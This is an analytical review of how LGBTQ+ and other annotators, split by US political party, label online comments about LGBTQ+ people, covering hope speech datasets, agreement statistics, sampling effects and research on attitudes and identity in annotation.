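A toxicity scale gives the same score, "not toxic", to praise for a gay couple, a factual remark about a court case and a complaint about petrol prices. Studies of toxicity and hate speech therefore miss any disagreement between LGBTQ+ and other annotators about what such comments express. Pofcher and colleagues used four labels for comments on American cable news, which show these disagreements. In each party, LGBTQ+ annotators called fewer comments irrelevant than other annotators did. LGBTQ+ Republicans also called more comments negative than other Republicans did, but the way the researchers distributed the comments may have caused part of that gap.

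### From peace messages to support for minorities

The term "hope speech" comes from research on the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. That February, a suicide bomber killed 40 members of an Indian police force in Kashmir, and the two countries came close to war. In *Hope Speech Detection*, Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2019) collected about two million comments on YouTube news videos about the crisis and looked for English ones that might calm it. They wanted to help platforms promote such comments as well as remove hostile ones. A comment counted as hope speech if it met any of eight criteria, such as urging both countries to be peaceful, or coming from an Indian or Pakistani who praised people on the other side. Comments with ethnic slurs or calls for violence were excluded.

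Only 49 of 2,000 randomly chosen comments (2.45%) qualified as hope speech, so the researchers used active learning, in which a classifier trained on the first labels helps choose the next comments for people to label. This produced 2,277 hope speech comments and 7,716 others. Two annotators labelled each round separately before discussing their differences, and their kappa never fell below 0.82. This is far higher than the 0.431 for the four labels in the LGBTQ+ study, probably in part because the hope speech annotators had explicit criteria and examples. The researchers report only that the two annotators were proficient in English, so it is impossible to tell whether an Indian and a Pakistani would have agreed as well.

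*HopeEDI* (Chakravarthi, 2020) extended the concept of hope speech to equality, diversity and inclusion, citing a 1978 speech by the gay rights activist Harvey Milk as an example. Its definition covered YouTube comments that "offer support, reassurance, suggestions, inspiration and insight". These included survival stories of gay, lesbian or transgender people and encouragement to follow Covid-19 guidelines. Of the dataset's 28,451 English comments, which cover several topics including LGBTIQ issues, 2,484 (8.7%) are labelled as hope speech.

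Eleven people labelled the English comments and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Chakravarthi calculated this after new annotators had relabelled the comments that had no majority label, which may have raised the figure. The published description gives the annotators' gender, education and nationality, but not their sexual orientation. Two of the eleven were non-binary, too few for a useful comparison.

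*PolyHope* (Balouchzahi, Sidorov and Gelbukh, 2022) uses "hope" in its everyday sense, classifying tweets by whether they express a desire or expectation about the future. A wish to see same-sex marriage abolished could count as hope under this definition, but it would be labelled negative in the LGBTQ+ study. Pofcher and colleagues, one of whom worked on the India–Pakistan study, kept the older definition of hope as speech that supports people or reduces hostility.

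### How the comments reached the annotators

Annotators labelled the cable news comments in three rounds, each with a very different mix of comments. In the first round, half of the 1,950 comments were supportive ones that a researcher had found in advance. The researchers chose the second round's 900 comments by certainty sampling. For each channel, they took the 150 comments that a classifier had most confidently classified as negative and the 150 it had most confidently classified as neutral.

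The third round used margin sampling. For each of the 12 possible combinations of the classifier's highest- and second-highest-scoring labels, the researchers took the 25 comments per channel with the smallest gap between the two scores. This added another 900 comments.

The table shows the majority labels for comments in each round, calculated from the published running totals. It excludes 250 first-round comments that the researchers set aside for testing.

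| Majority label | First round (1,700) | Second round (900) | Third round (900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 649 (38%) | 31 (3%) | 144 (16%) |
| Negative | 150 (9%) | 532 (59%) | 265 (29%) |
| Neutral | 87 (5%) | 140 (16%) | 87 (10%) |
| Irrelevant | 660 (39%) | 104 (12%) | 256 (28%) |
| Three different labels | 154 (9%) | 93 (10%) | 148 (16%) |

Annotators also disagreed more about comments that were hard for the classifier to label. All three chose different labels for 16% of comments in the third round, compared with 9% in the first.

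The annotated dataset has far more positive comments and far fewer irrelevant ones than a typical comment section. When Pofcher and colleagues ran their best classifier on 150,000 unseen comments, it labelled 76.5% irrelevant, 16.9% negative, 4.8% positive and 1.7% neutral. In the annotated dataset, the majority label was "irrelevant" for only 29% of comments and "positive" for 24%. The classifier makes many mistakes, particularly on neutral comments, but its estimate for positive ones is close to the 5.3% that a researcher found in the first random sample. The label shares of LGBTQ+ and other annotators therefore show how each group labelled a selected set of comments, not how much support or hostility either group would see on YouTube.

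Each of the 375 annotators labelled one batch of 30 comments, so nobody worked in more than one round. Half of them finished within about 12 minutes, or 24 seconds per comment. Each batch went to three people from different parties, any of whom could be LGBTQ+.

### Agreement across identity and party

Pairs of one LGBTQ+ and one non-LGBTQ+ annotator reached a kappa of 0.449. This figure alone is weak evidence about the effect of identity, because the two annotators usually also belonged to different political parties. It should be compared with the general level of agreement between annotators from different parties. The second column of figures treats every label except "positive" as a single category.

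| Pair of annotators | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, positive or not |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and Independent | 0.477 | 0.556 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.447 |
| Republican and Independent | 0.396 | 0.432 |
| Average of the three party pairs | 0.427 | 0.478 |
| LGBTQ+ and other | 0.449 | 0.498 |

Pairs of one LGBTQ+ and one non-LGBTQ+ annotator agreed slightly more, on both measures, than the average pair from different parties. This suggests that LGBTQ+ people do not read these comments very differently from everyone else. The mix of parties does not explain the result. There were 38 LGBTQ+ Independents, 31 LGBTQ+ Democrats and 29 LGBTQ+ Republicans, and weighting the three party kappas by the number of mixed-identity pairs possible with these counts gives 0.428, almost the same as the simple average.

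About 39% of the possible pairs from different parties have one LGBTQ+ and one non-LGBTQ+ annotator. If kappas could be averaged exactly, the other pairs would need a kappa of about 0.41 to produce the overall average. This calculation is rough and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.449 may well be chance. Still, the calculation gives no sign that a difference in identity reduces agreement.

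The most useful missing figure is the agreement between two LGBTQ+ annotators. Such pairs make up about 7% of the possible pairs, which would be roughly 760 pairs of labels in this dataset. If LGBTQ+ annotators agreed much more with each other than with other people, that would be evidence that they interpret the comments in a similar way, which the 0.449 cannot show.

Pofcher and colleagues conclude that political leaning affected disagreement more than sexual orientation did. The kappas fit that conclusion, since the two lowest involve Republicans.

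The parties nevertheless used the labels at almost the same rates, though Republicans often chose "negative" for different comments. Among LGBTQ+ and other annotators combined, Democrats chose "negative" for 29.2% of comments, Republicans for 29.8% and Independents for 29.1%. For "positive" the figures were 24.5%, 25.1% and 25.6%. All three parties labelled the same comments, so these rates are directly comparable.

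Two examples suggest how that can happen. One comment congratulated America, used the slogan "GO WOKE GO BROKE" and said that "Transheuser-Busch" deserved it. The name is a pun on Anheuser-Busch, a brewer that conservatives had boycotted over a promotion with a transgender influencer. The Republican annotator called the comment positive, and the other two called it negative. Another comment thanked someone for a story that showed how badly trans people are treated. The Republican called this one negative, and the other two called it positive.

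In both cases the Republican's label fits the comment's tone, which is cheerful in the first and unhappy in the second. The annotator may have labelled the mood instead of the attitude towards LGBTQ+ people, an easy mistake when the labels are "positive" and "negative". Or the annotator may have approved of the boycott and thought the sympathy was misplaced. A third possibility is that the annotator took "negative" to mean unfair, as another participant apparently did when objecting that comments "speaking truth about the alphabet mafia are not negative". The four labels still leave room for interpretation, though less than "toxic" does.

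### Which labels did each group choose?

The second version of *Hope vs. Hate* breaks down the label shares by party and identity. The last column gives the published *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups used the label equally often.

| Label | Party | LGBTQ+ | Other | Difference (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Democrat | 27.4% | 31.5% | −4.1 | 0.023 |
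| | Republican | 24.9% | 30.8% | −6.0 | 0.001 |
| | Independent | 28.1% | 31.6% | −3.5 | 0.038 |
| Negative | Democrat | 29.6% | 29.1% | +0.6 | 0.753 |
| | Republican | 36.8% | 27.7% | +9.1 | <0.001 |
| | Independent | 30.1% | 28.6% | +1.5 | 0.370 |
| Positive | Democrat | 25.3% | 24.3% | +1.0 | 0.543 |
| | Republican | 21.7% | 26.1% | −4.3 | 0.012 |
| | Independent | 27.7% | 24.7% | +3.0 | 0.059 |
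| Neutral | Democrat | 17.7% | 15.2% | +2.5 | 0.078 |
| | Republican | 16.5% | 15.3% | +1.2 | 0.405 |
| | Independent | 14.1% | 15.1% | −1.0 | 0.438 |

Only the "irrelevant" label shows a consistent and statistically significant gap in all three parties. Averaged over the parties, LGBTQ+ annotators use it about 4.5 percentage points less often than non-LGBTQ+ annotators, or for one or two fewer comments in a batch of 30.

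The labels that LGBTQ+ annotators used more often in place of "irrelevant" varied by political party. The largest increase was in "neutral" among Democrats, "positive" among Independents, and "negative" among Republicans. Only the Republican increase was statistically significant. These are differences between whole groups, so they cannot show which label an LGBTQ+ annotator would have given to a particular comment that someone else called irrelevant.

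If LGBTQ+ annotators recognise more comments as being about LGBTQ+ people, a toxicity study would detect only part of that difference. It would detect the difference when one annotator calls a comment irrelevant and another calls it hostile, but not when the other calls it supportive, because neither would rate the comment as toxic. This could help explain why the LGBTQ group in Goyal and colleagues' experiment rated comments only slightly more severely than the control group.

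LGBTQ+ Republican annotators labeled 36.8% of comments negative, compared with 27.7% for other Republicans and 29.6% for LGBTQ+ Democrats. They also had the lowest share of positive labels of all six groups. They may differ from other Republicans because they notice hostility that the others overlook, but that would not explain why they also chose "negative" much more often than LGBTQ+ Democrats and Independents did.

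The groups did not differ significantly on "neutral", but they may still disagree about which comments are neutral. Individual annotators chose the label about 15% of the time, but it was the majority label for only 9% of comments. The other three labels showed much smaller drops. "Negative", for example, made up 29% of individual labels and was the majority label for 27% of comments. Annotators therefore used "neutral" fairly often, but on different comments. Some may have used it for comments that take no side, and others for comments that they could not interpret or that seemed both supportive and critical.

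### Is the comment about LGBTQ+ people at all?

When annotators disagree about whether a comment is relevant, they can also disagree about whether it is hostile. In a comment about a swimmer, the commenter imagined how much faster "HE" would be in the water without "his junk slowing him down". The LGBTQ+ annotation was "negative" and the non-LGBTQ+ annotation was "irrelevant".

The sentence contains no word such as "transgender" or "gay". Someone who has not followed the debate about transgender women in sport could take it for a crude joke about a male swimmer, and on that reading would be right to call it irrelevant. Someone who has followed the debate will probably recognise that the target is a transgender woman, and will see the capitalised "HE" as a refusal to accept her as a woman. The two annotators may agree that such a refusal is hostile and disagree only about who the swimmer is.

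Pofcher and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of comments with different majority labels. The words that best distinguished relevant comments from irrelevant ones were mostly explicit, such as "transgender", "lgbt" and "gays". Words typical of irrelevant comments included "covid", "migrants" and "newsom", the surname of California's governor. When a comment alludes to LGBTQ+ people without using explicit words, its subject may not be obvious to everyone.

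Most annotators evidently recognised many references to biblical passages that people cite against homosexuality, since "Sodom", "Gomorrah" and "Leviticus" were among the words most typical of negative comments. Even so, a model trained on LGBTQ+ annotators' labels classified a question about why God destroyed Sodom and Gomorrah as negative, while one trained on other annotators' labels classified it as irrelevant.

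Missing an allusion is one form of the "missed harm" that Suvarna and colleagues describe. Similarly, an annotator who does not recognise a phrase or symbol of solidarity may call a supportive comment irrelevant. LGBTQ+ Independents' higher share of positive labels would fit this, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Another possible explanation for the gap on "irrelevant" is that LGBTQ+ annotators, who knew the survey was about attitudes towards their own community, saw a connection in comments that had none. Comments under these videos often drift to other political topics, and an attack on Democrats or "woke" companies can be hard to classify. The label shares cannot show which group was right about a particular comment. Researchers could find out by giving annotators the video's title and the earlier comments in the thread. If the gap comes from missed allusions, this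 context should make non-LGBTQ+ annotators label fewer comments irrelevant.

### Thirty labels from one person

The published *p*-values assume that every label is independent. The 29 LGBTQ+ Republicans gave 870 labels, which the test treats as if they came from 870 different people. But one person's labels are related, so these *p*-values are too low, just as the confidence intervals for the news comments were probably too narrow.

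A standard correction, the design effect, shows how much this matters. If each person gives *m* labels, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of a group's average is larger than the simple test assumes by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 30 labels per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The standard error therefore roughly doubles (√3.9 ≈ 1.97), and the 870 labels are about as informative as 223 independent ones. The table applies this correction to the five gaps with published *p*-values below 0.05.

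| Gap between LGBTQ+ and other annotators | Published *p* | *p* with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, negative | <0.001 | about 0.01 |
| Republicans, irrelevant | 0.001 | about 0.09 |
| Republicans, positive | 0.012 | about 0.20 |
| Democrats, irrelevant | 0.023 | about 0.25 |
| Independents, irrelevant | 0.038 | about 0.29 |

Only the Republican gap on "negative" is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the gap is the largest of 12 comparisons. A strict adjustment for 12 comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.004.

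After the correction, the gap on "irrelevant" is not significant within any single party, but it has the same direction in all three. When the parties are combined, the average gap is 4.5 points with a corrected *p*-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for a gap is stronger than the separate tests suggest. The lack of a significant gap on "neutral" is only weak evidence that no gap exists. For Democrats, the observed difference is 2.5 points and the corrected 95% confidence interval extends more than five points on either side of it, so the true gap could be sizeable.

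### Were the groups labelling the same kind of comments?

The three rounds also complicate the comparison, because LGBTQ+ and other annotators of the same party normally labelled different comments. Annotators in the second round received mostly negative comments, while those in the first received few negative ones, so two equally strict people would choose "negative" at very different rates if they worked in different rounds.

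A correlation of 0.1 may therefore also be too low for "negative" labels. If majority labels stand in for individual ones, the differences between rounds alone would create a correlation of about 0.2, which would make the Republican gap on "negative" borderline significant. The rounds probably have a smaller effect than this, because individual labels vary more than majority labels, but differences in how severely individual annotators judge comments would add to the correlation. For "irrelevant", the rounds alone would create a correlation of only about 0.06.

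An uneven spread of people over the rounds could alone produce the Republican gap. If people had been spread over the rounds by chance, about seven of the 29 LGBTQ+ Republicans would have been in the second round. Suppose there were eleven instead, and four fewer in the first round, with other Republicans taking their places. Judging by the majority labels in each round, LGBTQ+ Republicans would then choose "negative" 9 points more often than other Republicans (the observed difference was 9.1), "neutral" 2 points more often (observed 1.2), "positive" 6 points less often (observed 4.3) and "irrelevant" 5 points less often (observed 6.0).

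The close match does not prove that this happened. Chance would seldom divide people so unevenly between the rounds, though a smaller imbalance could account for part of the gap. This explanation fits Democrats and Independents less well. An excess of LGBTQ+ Democrats or Independents in the second round would have lowered their share of positive labels, but both groups chose "positive" slightly more often than other Democrats and Independents did. The rounds are therefore less likely to explain the gap on "irrelevant" than the Republican gap on "negative".

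The dataset includes information about each annotator, so other researchers can settle this. They could remove the effect of the rounds by comparing each LGBTQ+ annotator with the people who labelled the same 30 comments, and use a regression to account for party differences.

Almost a quarter of the Republican annotators, 29 people, said that they were LGBTQ+. That is a far higher share than among Republicans nationally, so these annotators may not be typical of LGBTQ+ Republicans elsewhere. The survey recorded only whether someone was part of the LGBTQ+ community, so it is not possible to tell whether gay men, lesbians and transgender people used the labels differently, as they did in the hate speech corpus that Giorgi and colleagues analysed. Annotators could decline to answer, but the published counts place all 375 under "yes" or "no", so anyone who declined must be among the 277 counted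 as not LGBTQ+.

### Later hope speech datasets

A second dataset with the same information about annotators would be the best check on these results, but later work on hope speech has mostly moved to other languages and subjects. *Hope Speech Detection in code-mixed Roman Urdu tweets* (2025) describes its annotators as native Urdu-speaking postgraduates in computer science. *AraHopeCorpus* (2026) returns to the original setting of armed conflict, with Arabic posts about Gaza. Pofcher and colleagues mention a 2023 collection of 1,650 Spanish tweets about LGBTQ+ topics as the closest earlier work on the subject.

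Hate speech datasets rarely include the details needed to compare the two groups either. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, found that more than half (78) report nothing about their annotators' demographics. Six report sexual orientation and three report political leaning.

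## Is the difference due to identity, or to politics and attitudes?

Gaps between LGBTQ+ and other annotators are hard to explain because few datasets record both sexual orientation and political leaning. A gap may come from the experience of being LGBTQ+, since someone who has heard a phrase used as an insult may notice hostility that other people miss. It may also come from beliefs that are more common among LGBTQ+ people, such as support for gay rights, in which case non-LGBTQ+ people with the same beliefs would tend to give the same labels. Annotators also differ in personality, in how carefully they work and in how readily they use the top of a scale, and these differences may have little to do with identity or politics.

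If identity itself affects labeling, LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ annotators with the same beliefs should still give different labels. If only beliefs matter, the gap between the groups should disappear among people who share them. If individual differences matter most, most disagreement should occur within each group, and knowing someone's identity should barely help predict their labels. Identity, beliefs and individual differences can all affect labels at the same time.

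Identity and beliefs are hard to separate because they tend to be correlated. In *Attitudes of registered physiotherapists in Israel toward people identifying as lesbian, gay*, non-heterosexual respondents had 4.58 times the odds of scoring above a cut-off for favourable attitudes, in a regression that also included gender and religiousness.

### How politics can produce an identity gap

Confounding occurs when a third characteristic is related to both identity and labels, producing a gap that looks like an effect of identity. In the invented example below, liberals call more comments hostile than conservatives do, and a larger share of LGBTQ+ annotators than non-LGBTQ+ annotators are liberal.

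| | LGBTQ+ annotators | Other annotators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are liberal | 80% | 40% | |
| Comments that liberals call hostile | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| Comments that conservatives call hostile | 22% | 20% | 2 points |
| Comments that the whole group calls hostile | 38% | 28% | 10 points |

The LGBTQ+ average is 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 22 = 38%, and the non-LGBTQ+ average is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28%. Among people with the same politics, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. The other 8 points come from the different mix of liberals and conservatives in each group.

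Those 8 points may still be a result of identity. If being gay led some annotators to adopt liberal views, identity affects their labels partly through politics, and holding politics constant removes that part of the effect from the estimate. But living in a large city may have made people both more liberal and more willing to say that they are LGBTQ+, in which case identity did not cause the 8 points. A regression on these numbers would give the same result in both cases, so it could not show which explanation is correct.

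Party is also a crude measure of political belief. LGBTQ+ Democrats may be more liberal than other Democrats, so a gap in labels that remains within a party could still be due to politics.

Kumar and colleagues surveyed annotators on general comments and found a gap between LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ annotators that remained after adjusting for political affiliation, so party alone does not explain it. Pofcher and colleagues compared the two groups within each party on comments about LGBTQ+ people, but found only small or uncertain gaps. Neither comparison held attitudes towards LGBTQ+ people constant.

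### Attitudes and ratings of racist posts

Some of the most detailed evidence on annotators' attitudes comes from research on race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked Americans how offensive and how racist they found posts. The main results concern anti-Black posts and posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The researchers left homophobia to future work, so their findings apply to comments about LGBTQ+ people only by analogy.

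Participants answered questions on seven attitudes: support for unrestricted speech, belief that hate speech is harmful, racist beliefs, traditionalism, empathy, altruism, and linguistic purism (the belief that there is one correct way to use English). The scale for racist beliefs covered resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English and five that contained swear words. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The table gives correlations for the anti-Black posts in the first study. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the characteristic gave lower ratings.

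| Characteristic | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.513 | −0.574 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.451 | 0.528 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.394 | −0.467 |
| Altruism | 0.380 | 0.441 |
| Conservative politics | −0.374 | −0.441 |
| Empathy | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | −0.206 | −0.237 |
| Linguistic purism | −0.154 | −0.167 |

Annotators' race mattered much less than racist beliefs or politics. Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59. This gap is 0.301 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 given the sample's racial mix. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation a characteristic accounts for, which is about 26% for racist beliefs, 14% for politics and 1% for race. Black and white annotators did not differ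 significantly on whether the posts were racist.

Sap and colleagues calculated each association separately, so these figures do not show how much race or politics would matter among people with the same beliefs. The strongest correlation is also partly a result of the study's design, because one of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism, and someone who agrees with it is unlikely to call it racist.

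The study with more posts also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but found no significant association with annotators' race or politics. It used only one question for each attitude and had far fewer participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Conservatives were more severe than liberals about some posts. They rated posts with swear words as more offensive (a correlation of 0.171), and the correlation with traditionalism was higher (0.252). In the study with 571 posts, they also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. If the same holds for comments about LGBTQ+ people, conservatives might be more lenient about a polite attack on gay people and more severe about a defence of gay people that is full of swear words. Their average severity could then match that of liberals even though the two groups object to different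 comments. Similarly, the parties in Pofcher and colleagues' study chose "negative" equally often, but for different comments.

### Stereotypes about the target group

An annotator's opinion of a particular group may matter more than general political outlook. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tested this with 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including gay people, on an eight-point scale. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and violence measured perceived warmth, and a rating of intelligence measured perceived competence. Participants then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed.

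For each extra point of competence that annotators attributed to a group, they applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about that group. Their warmth ratings had no significant effect. Annotators who gave the highest competence rating would label about 23% more posts as hateful than those who gave the lowest, for example 3.7 out of seven instead of 3. Each extra point of competence also lowered the odds of disagreeing with other annotators by about a quarter.

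The effect on hate labels is small, and the published estimate combines all eight groups, so the result for gay people alone could differ. The model included perceived warmth and competence but not participants' politics, which may explain part of the effect. For example, liberals were one of the eight groups, and a Democrat may both consider liberals more intelligent and object more to attacks on them.

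Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a second dataset, labelled by 18 trained research assistants. Posts were less likely to be labelled hateful if they mentioned groups that are associated with competence in the text of Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that trained annotators look for attacks on groups that are frequent targets of hate. But the posts about those groups may simply have been more hateful. Because this analysis measured stereotypes from word associations in Wikipedia, it does not show what the research assistants themselves believed.

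### More hate labels from the political right

In one experiment, conservatives used the label "hate speech" more than liberals did. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, studied 109 annotators on Mechanical Turk who labelled tweets for hate speech against women. The 140 tweets mentioned seven public figures, and the research team, which included a legal expert, had classified 50 of them as hateful. Each annotator labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then another 15 as one of five types of hate speech or "not hate speech".

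With two options, right-leaning annotators called 41.5% of tweets hate speech and left-leaning annotators 28.9%. With six options, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%. Women also chose "hate speech" more often than men with two options (42.4% against 31.4%), a gap almost as large as the political one, but the difference was not significant with six.

One possible reason is a protective attitude towards women. Annotators who scored higher on "benevolent sexism", the belief that men should cherish and protect women, gave more hate labels in both rounds (correlations of 0.337 and 0.496). Vulgar language may also have contributed, since conservatives judged swearing more harshly in Sap and colleagues' study.

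Careless labelling could also explain the result. With two options, right-leaning annotators matched the experts 62.6% of the time and left-leaning annotators 70.3%, while someone who labelled every tweet "not hate speech" would have matched them about 64% of the time. Random clicking produces many hate labels, especially when five of the six options are types of hate speech. Annotators who described themselves as less conscientious also gave more hate labels in the six-option round. The researchers removed people who failed at least one of two attention checks, but this may have missed some careless annotators. For these reasons, the result is weak evidence that conservatives see more hatred of women. It does show that annotators' politics does not reliably predict which way their labels will differ.

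Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other annotators. Several valued free speech and were reluctant to call a tweet hateful, but some said they followed a client's definition even when they disagreed, because clients can refuse to pay. Detailed instructions may therefore weaken the link between attitudes and labels. Sap and colleagues, by contrast, asked for people's own opinions, which left more room for attitudes to affect the labels.

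### Reactions to hostility about sexuality

Experiments suggest that heterosexual people can also react strongly to anti-gay speech. In *Attitudes Toward Gay Men and Lesbian Women Moderate Heterosexual Adults’ Subjective Stress*, Hahn, Seager van Dyk and Ahn (2020) randomly assigned 263 heterosexual Americans to watch one of two short videos. One showed people making anti-gay remarks in news clips, sermons and television programmes, and the other showed a walk through London. Participants rated their stress from 0 to 100 before and after watching.

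Stress rose by 11.5 points on average after the anti-gay video and fell by 1 point after the walk. The rise was about 4.5 points larger for each additional point of acceptance of gay men and lesbians on a five-point attitude scale. The fitted line implies a rise of about 16 points for the most accepting participants and no rise for the least accepting.

This is limited evidence that beliefs can produce a strong reaction in people outside the group. The difference between the two videos in how strongly attitudes predicted stress was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Hahn and colleagues measured stress, not labels, and a person can recognise a remark as hostile without feeling stressed by it. Because all the participants were heterosexual, the experiment cannot show whether gay people with equally accepting attitudes would have reacted more strongly.

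In *Effects of subtle heterosexism on gays, lesbians, bisexuals* (2005), 175 lesbian, gay and bisexual participants, mostly white college students, read scenarios in which heterosexual people said or assumed potentially offensive things about gay men or lesbians. Participants found the scenarios offensive and saw them as signs of prejudice. The study had no heterosexual comparison group, so it is unclear whether participants were responding to their own experience or to beliefs that many heterosexual students share.

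In *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025) asked 602 American players aged 13 to 25 to rate how dangerous they considered examples of hate speech, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous). Bisexual and asexual players gave an average rating of 4.2, and heterosexual players gave 3.8. Gay and lesbian players' average of 3.9 did not differ significantly from any other group's.

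The six kinds of hate speech in the survey were misogynistic, racist, white supremacist, antisemitic, anti-Muslim and anti-Asian. None was directed at LGBTQ+ people, so being targeted for one's sexuality cannot directly explain the gap, although experience of anti-LGBTQ+ harassment might make people more alert to other kinds of hate. A general difference in attitudes could also explain the gap.

Gender could account for part of the gap. Women in the survey rated hate speech as more dangerous than men did, and the share of women may have been higher among bisexual players than among heterosexual players. Wells and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time, so their results do not separate the effect of gender from that of sexual orientation. Orientation explained only about 3% of the variation in the overall ratings.

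### Predicting one person's labels

A difference between group averages, even a real one, is weak evidence about any one member. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member is called the ecological fallacy. Even if gay annotators call more comments toxic on average, a particular gay annotator may not be severe.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 of the participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey. The basic program passed each comment through a shared language model and then through a separate layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from about 22 labels. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third version had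 the same structure as the second but put people into groups at random, to show whether any improvement came from real group membership or just from a larger program.

Using real demographic groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups or no groups. For women's labels, for example, the average F1 score was 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. Predictions for gay annotators improved by several points on average, but the results varied widely between runs, and the sample had only 134 gay annotators.

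The basic program already had examples of each annotator's past labels, so the experiment tested whether adding the annotator's identity helped. If the program has learned that someone judges comments severely, the fact that the person is gay may add little. The researchers also expected group membership to be more useful for comments about those groups than for the survey's general comments.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of new annotators' labels. They trained the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 labels from five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Different versions received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number identifying the annotator.

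When the model predicted how annotators it had already seen would label new texts, their demographic profiles helped a little and their ID numbers helped much more. Adding the profile to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, adding the profile barely improved on using the text alone.

The researchers explain this by showing that a rare profile can identify an individual annotator. In the offensiveness dataset, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a non-binary white person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. A model can learn that person's habits from the profile without learning anything about non-binary people in general. In line with this, the profile helped most when it was unique to one annotator and gave no consistent benefit when it was common.

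These results suggest that individual differences matter more than demographic ones, but they do not settle the question for LGBTQ+ annotators, because the profiles left out sexual orientation and the texts were not chosen to be about any particular group. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found that demographic information improved predictions and annotator ID numbers made them worse. Another study they cite, on sexism, found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

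Personality may be one of the individual differences that such programs pick up. Sang and Stanton asked 170 people dozens of specific questions about one hateful post and one neutral post, such as whether the post encouraged violence. People who scored high on traits such as conscientiousness showed different patterns of answers from people who scored low. Because they used only two posts, the researchers could not tell whether those patterns would hold for other hate speech.

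### Weak predictors and systematic differences

Two groups can differ systematically in how they label comments even if group membership predicts individual labels poorly. Suppose LGBTQ+ annotators call 30% of comments hostile on average and other annotators call 25% hostile, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between individuals in each group. If these rates are normally distributed, a randomly chosen LGBTQ+ annotator will call a larger share of comments hostile than a randomly chosen other annotator only about 62% of the time. If the groups are the same size, identity accounts for about 4% of the variation between annotators.

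With 200 annotators in each group, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a 5-point gap. Using many annotators largely cancels out individual quirks but doesn't remove a difference between groups. If each of 10,000 comments received one label, replacing non-LGBTQ+ annotators with LGBTQ+ annotators would result in about 500 more comments being labeled hostile.

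Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) accept that group membership can give a useful starting estimate when nothing else is known about a person. In the example, 30% is a better first guess than 25% for a new LGBTQ+ annotator, but that person's own labels soon become a better guide.

The 500 extra labels would appear whether the gap came from annotators' identity or from their beliefs. The cause matters if a researcher cannot recruit enough LGBTQ+ annotators. Heterosexual people with similar beliefs could supply similar labels if beliefs produce the gap, but not if the gap depends on the experience of being LGBTQ+.

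## Why do the same words read differently?

Annotators' identity and beliefs affect their labels by changing how they read a comment. One annotator may recognise an indirect attack that another misses, or react to harsh words in a sentence that defends gay people. A term such as "homosexual" may sound neutral to one person and hostile to another. Annotators may also interpret the task differently, with some reporting their own reaction and others guessing how LGBTQ+ people would react. There is some evidence for each explanation, but only the research on the word "homosexual" is clearly causal, and its participants did not label comments.

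### Recognising indirect hostility

Goyal and colleagues published a few of the comments on which their LGBTQ and control groups differed most. One described homosexuality and "transgender sex" as "deviations from normal human behavior". All five LGBTQ annotators rated it toxic, and none of the five control annotators did. Another asked how a gay priest can sacrifice having a wife and family if he never wanted them. Four LGBTQ annotators rated it toxic, and no control annotators did.

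Neither comment contains a swear word or a direct insult, so an annotator has to find the hostility in the claim itself. Some readers may take "deviations" to mean only that most people are heterosexual, while others will recognise an old argument that gay people are sick or immoral. But the control annotators almost certainly knew whom the first comment was about, and some may have agreed with it. The researchers did not ask annotators for their reasons. One researcher sorted 100 comments with wide gaps into broad themes such as politics and religion, but these themes don't show whether annotators missed an implication or agreed with it.

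A third comment split the groups just as completely without mentioning sexuality. Its writer hoped that a parasite carried by cats would drive cat owners to suicide and so reduce their number. Every LGBTQ annotator rated the comment toxic, and no control annotator did. The wish appears in a long passage full of scientific vocabulary, which the control annotators may have read less carefully.

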